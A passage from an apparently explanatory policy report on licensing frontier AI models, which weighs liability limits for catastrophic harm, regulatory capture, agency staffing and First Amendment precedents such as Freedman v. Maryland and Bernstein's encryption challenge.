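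Liability avoids having to set a standard in advance. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. This works poorly for disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Take a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. If the developer is worth $500 billion, the most it can expect to lose is

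0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion,

and it has no financial reason to buy a $10 billion precaution. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but no insurer could cover $2 trillion either.

Drug law uses liability as well as licences. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* that FDA approval of a brand-name drug's label did not stop an injured patient from suing over an inadequate warning. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had ruled that the strictest kind of FDA approval did block many lawsuits over medical devices, because Congress had written the device law differently. An AI statute would have to specify whether a licence blocks lawsuits. Developers would probably accept a licence more readily if it did, but that protection would remove their incentive to look for risks beyond the regulator's list when the list is least complete.

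### Politics, capture and expertise

The Cato Institute's fear that officials would punish companies they dislike applies to any veto, including the FDA's. In 2011, for example, the health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge found the secretary's decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction.

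That case supports both sides. A published scientific review exposed the political decision, and a court could reverse it. But the campaign had begun with a petition in 2001, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before twelve years had passed. Appeals would have to be decided within weeks to help an AI developer. The threat of export controls is worse in this respect, because it can work without a written decision that the developer could appeal.

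Regulatory capture is a risk under every arrangement here. The June framework shows how it can happen without a licence, since three leading companies commented on the draft and many others could not read the final version. A licensing agency would at least normally have to publish its proposed rules and answer comments from small companies, users and critics. Large developers would still be better able to afford the application. One remedy is to base the fee and the amount of testing on a model's capability, so that a small company with a weak model pays little.

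A licensing agency would probably be limited most by staff. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act is less than 2% of the FDA's annual budget of about $7 billion, although the FDA also covers food, tobacco and much else. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, while leading AI researchers can earn several million. The FDA has long competed with richer drug companies for doctors and statisticians, which suggests a licensing agency could recruit too, but the FDA had decades to build a profession of reviewers. Congress could allow higher pay for a small technical staff and let the agency borrow experts from universities and national laboratories. Without such experts, the agency would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of their tests.

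### The First Amendment

The CAR T approvals do not help answer the constitutional question that an AI licence would raise, because a medicine is not speech. American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), it objected to a permit system for newspaper racks that left too much to a mayor's discretion. If releasing a model counts as speech, courts would probably strike down a licence with secret standards and no appeal.

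Whether the First Amendment protects an AI model as speech is unsettled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code because programmers use code to express ideas. A model's parameters have a weaker claim to protection, since no one can read them as an argument. The text that a model produces looks much more like speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

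The closest case to Fable is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to an export control rule that required a government licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed that the rule was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but it never settled the question because the government relaxed its rules first.

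A carefully written licence might survive a court challenge. Courts are more lenient towards laws that regulate what a product does than towards laws that regulate the ideas it expresses. A licence that depended on whether a model can break into computers would be much easier to defend than one that depended on whether its answers were biased or offensive. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also accepted national security reasons for a law that threatened to remove a very popular platform for speech. But Congress had passed that law after public debate, and the courts heard the company's challenge before the law took effect.

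The government cannot avoid these limits by using informal pressure. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike, though they may still try to persuade. A White House request to delay a model could count as either, depending on what officials said about the consequences of refusing.

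The constitutional objection is probably strongest for open-weight models, because posting a model's parameters for others to study resembles publishing more than selling access to a hosted service does. Such a release also cannot be undone, so a court's emergency order after publication would come too late. A legislature that wanted to license open-weight models would therefore need its best evidence of danger and its fastest appeals for those releases.
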